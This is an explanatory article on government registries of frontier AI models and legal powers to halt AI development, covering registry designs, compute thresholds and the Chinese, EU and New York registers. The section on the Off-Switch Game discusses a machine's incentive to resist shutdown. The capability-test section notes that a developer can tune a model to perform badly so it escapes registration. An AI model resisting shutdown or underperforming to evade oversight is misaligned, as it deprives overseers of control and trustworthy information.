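# Registries of frontier AI systems and legal powers to halt AI development

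## What a frontier AI registry and a legal off switch are

A frontier AI registry is a government record of the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that make them. A legal off switch is a power in law, with the means to enforce it, to stop the training, sale or use of an AI system. A government can have either without the other. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, proposed combining them. Developers would have to register any frontier model (one at least as capable as any yet released) with a national office, and customers could use only registered models. Officials could then take a model off the market by cancelling its registration.

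### From chips to customers

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths, called weights, are learned in training rather than written by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes this process. Developers first gather and clean text, images and other data from across the internet. In pre-training, they run this data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Building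 a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The developer ends up with what is essentially a file of numbers. Most companies at the frontier keep that file on servers they control and let customers send it queries through a chat page or an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call on the model. Others publish the file as open weights, which anyone may download and run. Under a stop order, a company that serves a model from its own machines can cut off every customer, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can more easily remove the safeguards from open weights.

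Law can intervene at several points along this path: the chips, the training run, the release of the finished model, its sale, and its use. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the research group LawAI, divides the later stages further, into the firms that build applications, the platforms that support them, and the end users. Chips are the easiest to count. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that frontier training needs many chips, that large numbers of chips are detectable, and that few companies make them. It also acknowledges that better algorithms and scattered computing could make chips a less effective point of control.

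Hadfield's registry applies when a model is sold or used. It does not stop a training run, and a company that builds a powerful model only for its own researchers may never sell it.

### Registration, licensing and emergency orders

Registration requires a developer to make itself or its model known to a government office, but not to meet any safety standard. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority finds that the applicant has met set requirements. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) adds mandatory standards as a separate tool. The paper, which Hadfield co-wrote, is the fullest design for a registry so far. Mandatory standards govern how an activity is done, as food hygiene rules do, and regulators may enforce them after a product is on sale without ever withdrawing it. A licence determines who may do the activity at all, and comes with a way to take the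 product off the market.

Licensing had prominent support early on. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval schemes for AI, the chief executives of OpenAI and RAND, Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, spoke in favour of it before the US Senate, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a bipartisan framework. McKernon and colleagues advise against building licensing into a registry because tests for dangerous behaviour and standards for AI safety are still immature, so an authority would be enforcing requirements whose effects nobody understands well.

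A third kind of power is an emergency order, in which a government tells one developer to restrict, slow or shut down one system after a defined incident. The order doesn't require a register, though a register would help officials find out whom to contact.

These categories overlap in practice. If officials can cancel a registration because a model proves dangerous, and not only because its developer lied on the form, the registry already has one of the features that McKernon and colleagues assign to licensing, the power to remove a model from the market. It lacks only the examination beforehand. When a listener at a 2023 talk asked Hadfield how registration differed from licensing, she replied that registration evolves into licensing as the office adds requirements. The 2024 design, by contrast, states that the registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Both statements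 can be sincere, but a company deciding whether to support a registry has reason to ask whether it will still be only a registry in ten years.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the law should regulate large AI developers as companies, rather than regulating their models or how people use them.

### Whether a machine can be turned off, and who may order it

Computer scientists were discussing off switches well before lawyers were, but in a different sense. They worry that a capable machine might prevent anyone from switching it off, because it cannot achieve its goal while off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. A robot has the goal of benefiting a human but is uncertain what would do so. It can carry out an action at once, which is worth an amount U to the human, or switch itself off,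 which is worth zero. It can also announce the action and wait, leaving the human free to press the switch.

A rational human will press the switch only if U is negative, so by waiting the robot keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with zero. Suppose the robot puts a 60% chance on U being +10 and a 40% chance on its being −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 minus 4), while waiting is worth 6, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. Waiting has no advantage if the robot is certain about U, and it can be worse than acting at once if the robot is fairly sure and the human makes many mistakes. In the paper's example, it would be irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off button. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) recasts the model in more formal game theory, but it is still about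 the machine's incentives.

A strong AI system today runs across many computers, so it can't be shut down by unplugging one machine, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains. A developer can still have a shutdown capability, the technical means to slow, restrict or turn off its own system.

None of this settles whether anyone has the authority to order a shutdown and be obeyed. Hadfield (2023), in *Building an Off Switch for AI*, a talk given that December, drew on events at OpenAI the month before. The company's non-profit board, which had the formal authority to put safety ahead of profit, dismissed Altman, but he was back within days. The columnist Ezra Klein concluded that there was no off switch. On that reading, the board was a "paper tiger", in Hadfield's words, once billions of dollars were at stake. The servers could have been unplugged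 within hours, but there was no authority that investors, staff and customers had to respect.

A government may also have the legal authority to halt a system but no practical way to do it. If a company has published its model's weights, a court or ministry with undisputed authority over that company still can't stop other people from using the copies on their own machines by ordering the company to shut the model down.

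### Where the proposals came from

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If they would not, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the request covered neither AI research in general nor systems already on the market. The leading laboratories carried on training, although more than 30,000 people had signed the letter by its first anniversary, according to Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*.

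The letter also called for new regulators and for "oversight and tracking" of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. Hadfield signed it. By her own account, she sketched the registry about four days later to answer the question of what anyone should do with a pause if they got one.

The sketch became an article in July, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), written for the Carnegie Endowment. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was the Endowment's president at the time. Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher, and Hadfield, as the article states, had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018. They proposed that governments set up national registries for models above a threshold, and that developers be required to disclose basic facts about those models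 in confidence. It would also become unlawful for companies, individuals or governments to deploy an unregistered model or use its services.

The article does not mention an off switch. Deregistration, the suspension or cancelling of a registration, appears in it only as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. By the December talk, five months later, deregistration had become central to the proposal. Officials could refuse or withdraw registration when they discovered a vulnerability, which would shut the model out of its market and cut off the revenue that funds the next one. Hadfield compared the scheme to the rules that require employers to check a worker's right to work and banks to check their customers. Buyers would have to verify that a model is registered, so thousands of compliance departments would share the work of enforcement with the state.

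MIRI came to the same phrase separately. Its executive director, Nate Soares, had also signed the pause letter, but the institute wanted much more than a six-month pause. In a May 2024 strategy statement, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In what it called a less dramatic request, it asked governments and laboratories to install an "off-switch" in the meantime, so that they could shut everything down if they later chose to. A year later, Barnett and Scher defined the Off Switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to stop dangerous AI projects globally, and a Halt as the use of that infrastructure to impose a moratorium that might last decades.

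Hadfield and MIRI use the term "off switch" for different things. Hadfield's acts on a single model in one country, through the model's customers. MIRI's would act on a whole field of research across the world, chiefly through control of chips, and would require international agreement. Hadfield presents registration as routine legal infrastructure, while MIRI openly wants a halt. Even so, MIRI's *Summary* of the 2025 paper argues that the capacity to stop should be uncontroversial even among people who see no present need to use it. That may be optimistic, because a capacity to shut down an industry changes how investors and rival states behave before anyone uses it. Barnett and Scher also accept that an authoritarian government could abuse such a capacity.

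### The legibility argument

The case for a registry rests on a claim about how states work, not on a belief that AI is about to do something terrible. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) sets out the claim most fully: "you can't regulate what you can't see". Hadfield calls this kind of visibility "legibility", a term she takes from the political scientist James Scott. Early states needed maps showing who held which plot before they could tax land, and fixed surnames before they could keep track of people. Registers of births, land and companies followed, and courts and regulators now take them for granted.

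Until late 2022, in Hadfield's account, regulators could see well enough how AI was being used. If a bank used a program to score loan applicants, or a manufacturer built one into a medical scanner, the regulator of banks or scanners could examine it there. Hadfield identifies three changes since then. First, the new models are general-purpose, so no list of uses can cover them. She compares them to electricity, which governments regulate directly as well as through the appliances that run on it. Second, nobody can yet explain why the models behave as they do. Third, private companies build the models and protect them as trade secrets. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but no university can afford to rebuild a frontier model and experiment on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this last point and finds that outsiders know least about systems that companies use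 only internally. A registry that requires developers to register only when they want to deploy in the market would not cover those systems.

Older registers show what the idea can deliver, and also how far the word stretches:

- A company must register before it can do business as a company, and must name an agent who will accept legal papers on its behalf. The state does not ask whether the business plan is sound. The point is that anyone with a claim can find someone to sue.
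- In the United States, makers of medical devices register their establishments and list their products with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency also keeps a database that identifies individual devices by model and version, and another that collects reports of injuries and malfunctions.
- Laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins register under the Federal Select Agent Program. They disclose which agents they hold, who has access and what security they have. Inspectors check the answers, and key staff undergo background checks.

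Of these, only company registration resembles the 2023 proposal. The device and pathogen registers belong to much stricter systems that include approvals or inspections and draw on a mature science of what can go wrong. They are good evidence that governments can run confidential technical registers for risky products, but little evidence of how much a register achieves on its own. Scott's book also supports the proposal only in part, since it is largely about state schemes that failed because officials mistook their simplified records for reality. An AI registry could have the same problem, because it would hold only the information someone had thought to ask for.

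Hadfield, whose sources go up to mid-2025, found it striking that the United States registered pesticides, securities and cars but had no registration system specific to AI. In the 2023 talk, she called the situation a "wild west".

### The case that existing law is enough

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disagrees and says AI is "far from the Wild West", because laws against fraud, discrimination and other abuses apply whether or not the wrongdoer used a computer. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise points out that bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already enforce technology-neutral statutes against deception and discrimination. It argues that a special law for AI risks forbidding useful things while missing harmful ones, and that the cost of complying falls hardest on small firms, which cannot spread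 it over large sales.

An older dispute about the internet lies behind this. *No new acronyms required*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, traces it to Judge Frank Easterbrook. He warned against inventing a "Law of the Horse", a separate body of law for each new object, when courts could apply existing general rules. Lawrence Lessig answered that targeted additions to the law sometimes make sense, and that markets, social norms and technical design can govern conduct as forcefully as statutes.

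Hadfield and colleagues, who advocate registration, conceded in 2023 that existing laws already prohibit many of the most troubling things people could do with these models. But they argued that officials need to know which models exist, who controls them and what they can do before they can enforce existing laws on weapons or exports. This is a fair answer, and a registry is arguably the sort of borrowing from established law that Easterbrook recommended. The small-firm objection is also weaker than usual for now, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It would become stronger if cheaper models crossed the threshold.

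Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), who are not hostile to regulation as such, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* and cautioned that such proposals often fail to match the problem they are meant to solve. How much a registry helps depends on where the danger lies. If the danger is what people do with AI, a law such as a fraud statute can deal with it, and a registry adds little beyond information. If the danger is the model itself, because it could help a novice build a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control, punishing misuse afterwards comes too late. Leading researchers disagree about this second danger. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it very seriously, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, dismisses it. Hadfield argues that governments need not settle the question before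 requiring registration, because registration is how they would find out who is right. This argument works for the register but less well for the off switch, because an official who strikes a model off for being dangerous has to be able to tell that it is, using the same immature tests that led McKernon and colleagues to advise against licensing.

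## Which systems would be registered and what developers would disclose

A registry needs rules for which models must be registered and what developers must disclose about them. In 2023 Hadfield and colleagues briefly suggested a threshold slightly above GPT-4 and a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would keep the model itself and the data files. A year later McKernon and colleagues developed this into a design with specific numbers.

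In Hadfield's account, the threshold is meant to mark the point where government can no longer see what developers are building, not the point where models become dangerous. She therefore doesn't have to prove that a model just above the threshold is riskier than one just below it, though someone still has to decide where to set it.

### The entry tests

Under the 2024 design, a developer must register a model that meets any one of four tests:

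- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- Its training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one.
- It uses at least 10¹² active parameters when running. Parameters are chiefly the model's weights. Some models use only a fraction of them on any given input, and that fraction is the active part.
- It took at least 10²³ FLOP, and it either learned mainly from data about a high-risk field or has shown that it makes work in such a field easier for newcomers. The fields are nuclear technology, chemical weapons and toxicity, biology, cybersecurity, and the ability of an AI to copy or improve itself.

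McKernon and colleagues chose the first three numbers to exclude every model on the market before January 2024 and include the next generation. The largest training set they knew of, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, held 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens, about a sixth of the threshold. They put the highest known training compute at about 10²⁵ FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The fourth number comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which applied it only to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

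They would rather have tested for dangerous abilities directly, but considered the available tests inadequate, so they used size, data and compute as stand-ins. Research on "scaling laws" shows that models generally become more capable as these three grow, especially if they grow in the right proportions. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given standard halves every eight or nine months, so an official would have to keep revising the thresholds.

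### The arithmetic at the threshold

A common rule of thumb gives the compute for a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. This estimate covers only pre-training, and for a model that uses part of its network at a time, it counts only the active parameters.

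Training a model with 4 × 10¹¹ (400 billion) parameters on 3 × 10¹³ tokens takes 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer does not have to register it. Training it on 5 × 10¹³ tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer must register it. A model of this size reaches the compute threshold at about 4.2 × 10¹³ tokens. The same formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, so in 2024 the threshold was only about two and a half times what an existing model had used, not ten times.

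Whether a model near the threshold is covered depends on how its compute is counted. McKernon and colleagues count post-training as well as pre-training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the Carnegie paper that favours regulating companies over models, cites estimates that post-training takes 10 to 20% of the total. Suppose our developer uses 3.6 × 10¹³ tokens, which makes 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training. The total is then 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP if post-training is 10% of it, which leaves the model exempt, or 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP if post-training is 20%, which means the model is covered. The design also lets reported compute differ by 10% from an independent assessment, which is a wide margin for a number that decides whether the law applies.

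The data test matters for small models trained on very large datasets. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10¹⁴ tokens takes only 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the model still has to be registered. The parameter test will seldom be the only test a model meets, because a model with a trillion active parameters also meets the compute test once its training data exceeds about 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens.

If one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, both illustrative assumptions, then reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs about $174 million. This covers only the computing for one successful run, not salaries, data or failed experiments.

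On the same assumptions, the 10²³ FLOP in the fourth test cost about $174,000, which a university or a small start-up could afford. A low threshold is easy to defend for a model that helps people make pathogens. But cybersecurity includes many ordinary products, so a rule covering any model trained mainly on cybersecurity data would reach far more developers than the handful people usually have in mind for a frontier registry.

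### What a compute test misses

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no finding in the research literature links that number to catastrophic risk. They accept the use of proxies, which are common in law, but argue that this one became outdated almost immediately.

The same month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such a model does better on many tasks the longer it runs, and the compute it uses while running (inference compute) does not count as training compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

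A similar problem arises from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, break a job into parts or work alongside copies of itself. A hundred small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large one, though each took little compute to train. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that customers can also improve a model after release with further training, better prompts or added tools. A regulator might find a model harmless and learn months later that somebody had made it much more capable.

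Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model picks up some of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute, which raises the question of whether the compute that produced those answers should count towards the small model's total. Ball and Ramakrishnan list this question about machine-made training data among several that a compute test raises. Others concern runs that crash and restart, models that go on learning after release, and new designs that a registered model helped to discover. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that each question has an answer, but legislators have to write the answers into law, and if two states answer differently, a model may be covered in one and exempt in the other.

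A compute threshold is better for identifying companies than for identifying models, because a company that offers a capable small model below the threshold will often have a larger one above it.

### Capability, cost and revenue

A capability test would address what people worry about. One advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, proposed including a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, among its criteria. Guha and colleagues describe how such a test can overrate or underrate a model. A mediocre model scores well when exam questions have leaked into its training data, and a developer that wants to avoid registration can adjust a capable model to do badly.

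Ball and Ramakrishnan raise an objection that matters more for a registry, which is that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings legal duties. A registry exists to collect what developers know, so its rules should not discourage them from looking.

Legislators added a cost test to SB 1047 to keep the law from spreading to smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. A model was covered only if its compute also cost at least $100 million. On the assumptions above, $100 million buys 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so every model above the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also meets the cost test, which therefore has no effect. If the price halves to $1.25 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $87 million and is exempt, and the effective threshold rises to about 1.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another halving raises it to 2.3 × 10²⁶.

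Developers also get more out of each operation over time. If the compute needed to reach a given standard halves every eight months, a developer can match the original model after two years with an eighth of the compute. That would cost about $22 million even if chip prices had stayed the same, and neither test would apply.

Revenue is easier to check because companies already report it, and some statutes now in force use it. Guha and colleagues describe a bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have required licences for generative AI platforms above set levels of monthly users and annual sales. But a revenue threshold can miss a well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model long before it sells anything, or keeps the model for its own use.

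### Registering the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law only to large developers. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten firms at the frontier in the United States, and expect that group to change much more slowly than the technology. Legislators can also follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

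This approach covers risks that come from a company's conduct rather than from the properties of a model. For example, a company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to screen its staff for saboteurs, or use a powerful system in-house to trade on financial markets.

An obvious way to avoid the $1 billion spending threshold is to split the spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that company, labour and banking law already have ways of treating related firms as one, and that splitting would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous capabilities spreading to firms well behind the frontier. A firm that distilled another developer's model for a few million dollars, for example, would fall far below the threshold.

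A registry used to take individual models off the market must identify those models, so a list of companies is not enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid, in which the law covers a developer once it has trained at least one model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP or $100 million. If that developer then had to list every model it offers, the registry would include small but capable models such as o1-mini. This seems to fit Hadfield's purpose better than either approach alone.

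### What counts as one model, and when to register it

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers group similar models into a family and report in full on the most capable version in each respect. A full report on every model would overwhelm both the developer and the registry. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, was released as eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the family later grew to at least fifty. The proposal is based on the FDA's practice of letting a manufacturer register a drug once for several dose strengths.

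A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous best by some margin in size, compute, data or a specific dangerous ability. The suggested margin is 20%. Otherwise the developer would report only the version's name. For example, if the best version so far took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then on compute alone, one at 1.4 × 10²⁶ would need only a name and one at 1.5 × 10²⁶ would need a full entry. After two years, any new version would start a new family, because better methods may have made it far more capable at the same size.

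Developers would be tempted to group all their models into one family. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues would hold every model in a family to the strictest requirement that applies to any of them. This deterrent will be weak at first, when the registry requires little beyond reporting. Ball and Ramakrishnan think grouping models into families is avoidable. They would have companies report on new capabilities and risks across all their systems, both at regular intervals and whenever they make a major decision, so that reporting would not depend on whether a model is "new".

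Developers would register a model before deploying it publicly, including through an API. Other regulators step in earlier. The FDA requires an application before clinical trials, the Environmental Protection Agency registers pesticides before manufacture, and nuclear regulators review a plant from the design phase. McKernon and colleagues decided against earlier registration because early figures would be unreliable and many experimental models never reach the public. They accept that a model can do harm before release if it escapes control during testing or someone steals its weights, and they say governments should eventually be able to see what happens during development as well.

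Developers would then review their entries twice a year. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports that would include a forecast of the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought that quarterly filing would add pressure without adding much information, and that annual entries would be out of date before the next review.

### The form

The table sets out what developers would report and what they could leave out.

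| Subject | What the developer reports | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal and trade names, registration or tax number, legal structure, address, emergency contact | Board members, revenue, ownership and major clients, which are optional extras |
| Model | Family and version names, date of release, whether it is on sale or recalled | |
| Openness | Licence terms; whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code | |
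| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and average active parameters | |
| Compute | All training, including later fine-tuning, to within 10% | |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%; types, such as text, labelled images of people, voices or genetic data | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, major innovations, external memory, kinds of input and output | Anything detailed enough to let a rival copy it |
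| Hardware | Total computing capacity for training and running the model; whether it runs in the cloud, and whose | Locations and detailed inventories |
| Security | Measures protecting weights, data, source code and personal information | |
| Tests | Methods and results of any evaluations, including successful attempts to defeat safeguards | Tests the developer did not run, since none is compulsory |
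| Uses | Main purpose in plain language, major other uses, links to documentation | A complete list of possible uses |
| Monitoring | Safety indicators watched after release, the levels that trigger a response, response plans and how the company reviews them | |

As a compromise, McKernon and colleagues leave sources out of the entry on training data for now, because developers keep them secret for commercial reasons and to avoid lawsuits. Hadfield put sources back on the list in 2026.

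Officials may learn less from the technical rows than their precision suggests. Guha and colleagues argue that knowing how a system performs is more useful than knowing how it was built, because researchers still can't reliably predict a system's behaviour from what went into it. Their example is Galactica, a model that Meta trained on carefully selected scientific text but that produced falsehoods much as models trained on the open web did. If they are right, the test results are the most valuable part of the form, but they are also the part where developers have the most discretion, because a developer that ran few tests has little to report.

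Almost all of this would be confidential, and only approved officials could read it. The public could search for a model and see whether its developer had registered it, which buyers would need to know if they had a duty to verify registration. Registered developers would also get a digital certificate and a logo. Hadfield compares this to the tax system, where the state sees commercial details that the public does not. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank, but it also keeps their disclosures from outside researchers who might notice false statements.

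### False and empty filings

American law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of sampled trials broke the reporting rules, although late reporting could bring penalties of thousands of dollars a day. Officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health avoided imposing those penalties. Developers could similarly break the rules of even a well-designed AI registry if officials were unwilling to enforce them.

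An accurate filing can also be useless. In The Verge's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, worried that licensing would become a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies carry on as before without real liability. This concern applies even more to registration, because a company has no standard to meet.

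Hadfield and colleagues rely on substantial penalties, with deregistration as the minimum. They also expect most honest companies to comply, so companies that evade a simple requirement would draw attention. There is some evidence that registration improves honesty. Guha and colleagues cite research finding that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register.

Officials can check some of the answers against each other. A developer reports active parameters, tokens and compute, and for pre-training those figures should roughly fit the formula above. If officials also asked how long the run lasted, they could compare the reported compute with the capacity of the hardware. A cluster of 50,000 chips, at the speed assumed earlier, needs about 58 days for 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could report false figures that agree with each other, but it would have to keep cloud providers and staff from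 contradicting them. Officials can't check test results this way, so to find out whether a developer has left out an alarming one, they need inspectors, access to the model or an employee willing to talk.

### A target for spies

A register would put the secrets of competing companies in one place. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that governments have had security failures. In 2015, hackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. On another occasion, a nun and two other pacifists got into a site holding enriched uranium and stayed for several hours.

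The proposed registry would protect sensitive information mainly by collecting less of it. Developers would not submit model weights or data centre locations, and their descriptions of architecture would not be detailed enough to reproduce the model. Someone who stole the whole register would therefore not have a working model. The proposal also recommends strict access rules and recognised standards for information security.

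Test results would still be a problem, because a report explaining how testers got past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to do the same, and a description of a company's defences would help someone break in. Officials need these entries to judge whether a model is dangerous, so leaving them out would defeat much of the registry's purpose. They could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices and keep only a summary, though that would make it harder to re-examine the evidence when something goes wrong.

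### Too little expertise in government

Guha and colleagues doubt that agencies could run even a simple register well. Listing the AI systems that the US government was using took researchers, including about 30 Stanford students, more than a year. A later executive order required agencies to publish their own lists, but at most half of those with known uses of AI did so. Customs and Border Protection declined to classify its facial scanning as AI. There are even more AI systems outside government. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held more than 120,000 in 2023.

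A high threshold excludes nearly all of those models, so the last figure is less alarming than it looks. If ten companies each had three families on the register and updated them twice a year, the office would receive 60 routine filings annually. A small staff could read those but might not be able to judge them. *Check Before Launch*, a 2026 paper from the American think tank Third Way, says that the $15 million budget of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, is too small to assess their safety reliably and systematically. That budget is less than a tenth of the illustrative cost of one training run at the threshold.

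Hadfield answers that government would acquire the expertise through the register, which she calls a "seed crystal" for whatever agencies later prove necessary. McKernon and colleagues would keep the work inside government for the same reason, and cite the failures of credit rating agencies before 2008 and of Boeing's self-certification as warnings against contracting it out. Building expertise this way is plausible for an office that begins by reviewing registration forms, but less convincing if the office has to decide in its first year whether to take a widely used model off the market.

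### From registration to licensing

Companies willing to register their systems may still fear that licensing will follow. Hadfield expected in 2023 that added requirements for particular tests, methods or proofs of safety would turn registration into licensing. An article she co-wrote that year called registration an important foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need.

In their 2024 report, McKernon and colleagues deny that a registry would be a "foot in the door" for licensing. They would keep any licensing scheme separate and adopt one only if evidence supports it. But in their chapter on testing, they propose making evaluations a condition of registration once better ones exist. Since they would also bar the sale of unregistered models, developers would have to complete set tests before selling a model. If developers also had to pass them, registration would effectively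 be a licence.

Guha and colleagues find the boundary between registration and licensing generally blurry. They note that the United States "registers" pesticides, but only after the Environmental Protection Agency has weighed the costs and benefits of each one. They also warn that heavy requirements would favour large companies over newcomers.

None of this shows that the slide would be a mistake. If reliable tests for dangerous abilities become available, a government would need a good reason not to use them. But the assurance in the 2024 report does not bind anyone. A legislature could offer a firmer one by fixing the questions in statute and requiring the office to accept every complete and truthful form. The office could then have no power to cancel a registration because a model is dangerous, so the legislature would have to give that power to another body or do without it.

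## AI registers already required by law

By mid-2025, China had been running a registration system specific to AI for three years and the European Union's was about to start, but the United States still had none. New York opened its own in November 2026. None of the three closely follows the design that McKernon and colleagues drew up. China's system lists services, the EU's lists models and high-risk systems, and New York's lists companies.

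### China

China has one register for algorithms and another for generative AI, both run by the national internet regulator. Since March 2022, companies have had to register any recommendation algorithm that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, such as the one behind a news feed, within ten working days of launch. They report the algorithm's name and type, where they use it, and their own assessment of its risks. The regulator publishes part of each entry. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, added a filing requirement for chatbots, image generators and similar services.

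In China, the duty to file depends on a service's audience, not on training compute. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains that the duty covers services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation, and that providers file through local branches of the regulator. A small model behind a popular companion app therefore has to be on the register. The 2023 rules exempt anyone who offers no service to the public in mainland China, so a company does not have to register a frontier model that it uses only in its own laboratory.

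The register has grown quickly. At the end of 2025 it held 748 generative AI services and 435 applications built on them, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice issued on 20 November. The register gained 133 services in September and October, compared with 48 in January and February. Three of the 133 run on the user's phone.

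Apps are counted separately because they follow a different procedure. A company that offers its own model completes a national filing, while one whose app calls a model already on file, through an API or otherwise, registers with the local branch. Once the app is live, the company must show users the model's name and its filing or launch number, in a prominent place or on the product page.

Chinese officials call the national procedure *bei'an*, which means putting something on record, but for generative AI it is closer to licensing. The company has to submit a safety assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, it should test the system on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, many of them about political content, and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. Hadfield's registry would collect the results of any tests developers had run, but would not set a pass mark.

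A company that fails to file a recommendation algorithm gets a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, officials can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). For a large company, the fine is trivial and the suspension is the more serious penalty. If a generative AI provider will not correct a breach, officials can order it to suspend its service. They can also have a non-compliant foreign service blocked. Unfiled generative AI products were among the first targets of a national enforcement campaign that began in April 2025.

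### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the 2024 registry design. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with an estimated 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold but below the 2024 design's. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk, based on, for example, its capabilities or number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that, as an exception, the model does not pose systemic risk.

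The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. At the speed assumed earlier, a cluster of 50,000 chips performs 10²⁵ operations in about six days. The Commission should therefore learn about a large model while it is still in training, whereas under the 2024 design officials would not learn about it until just before release.

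The notification need only contain information showing whether the model meets the test. Developers must also keep technical documentation on matters such as architecture, training data and compute, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission must publish a list of the models while protecting trade secrets. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also has a separate power to restrict or recall a model.

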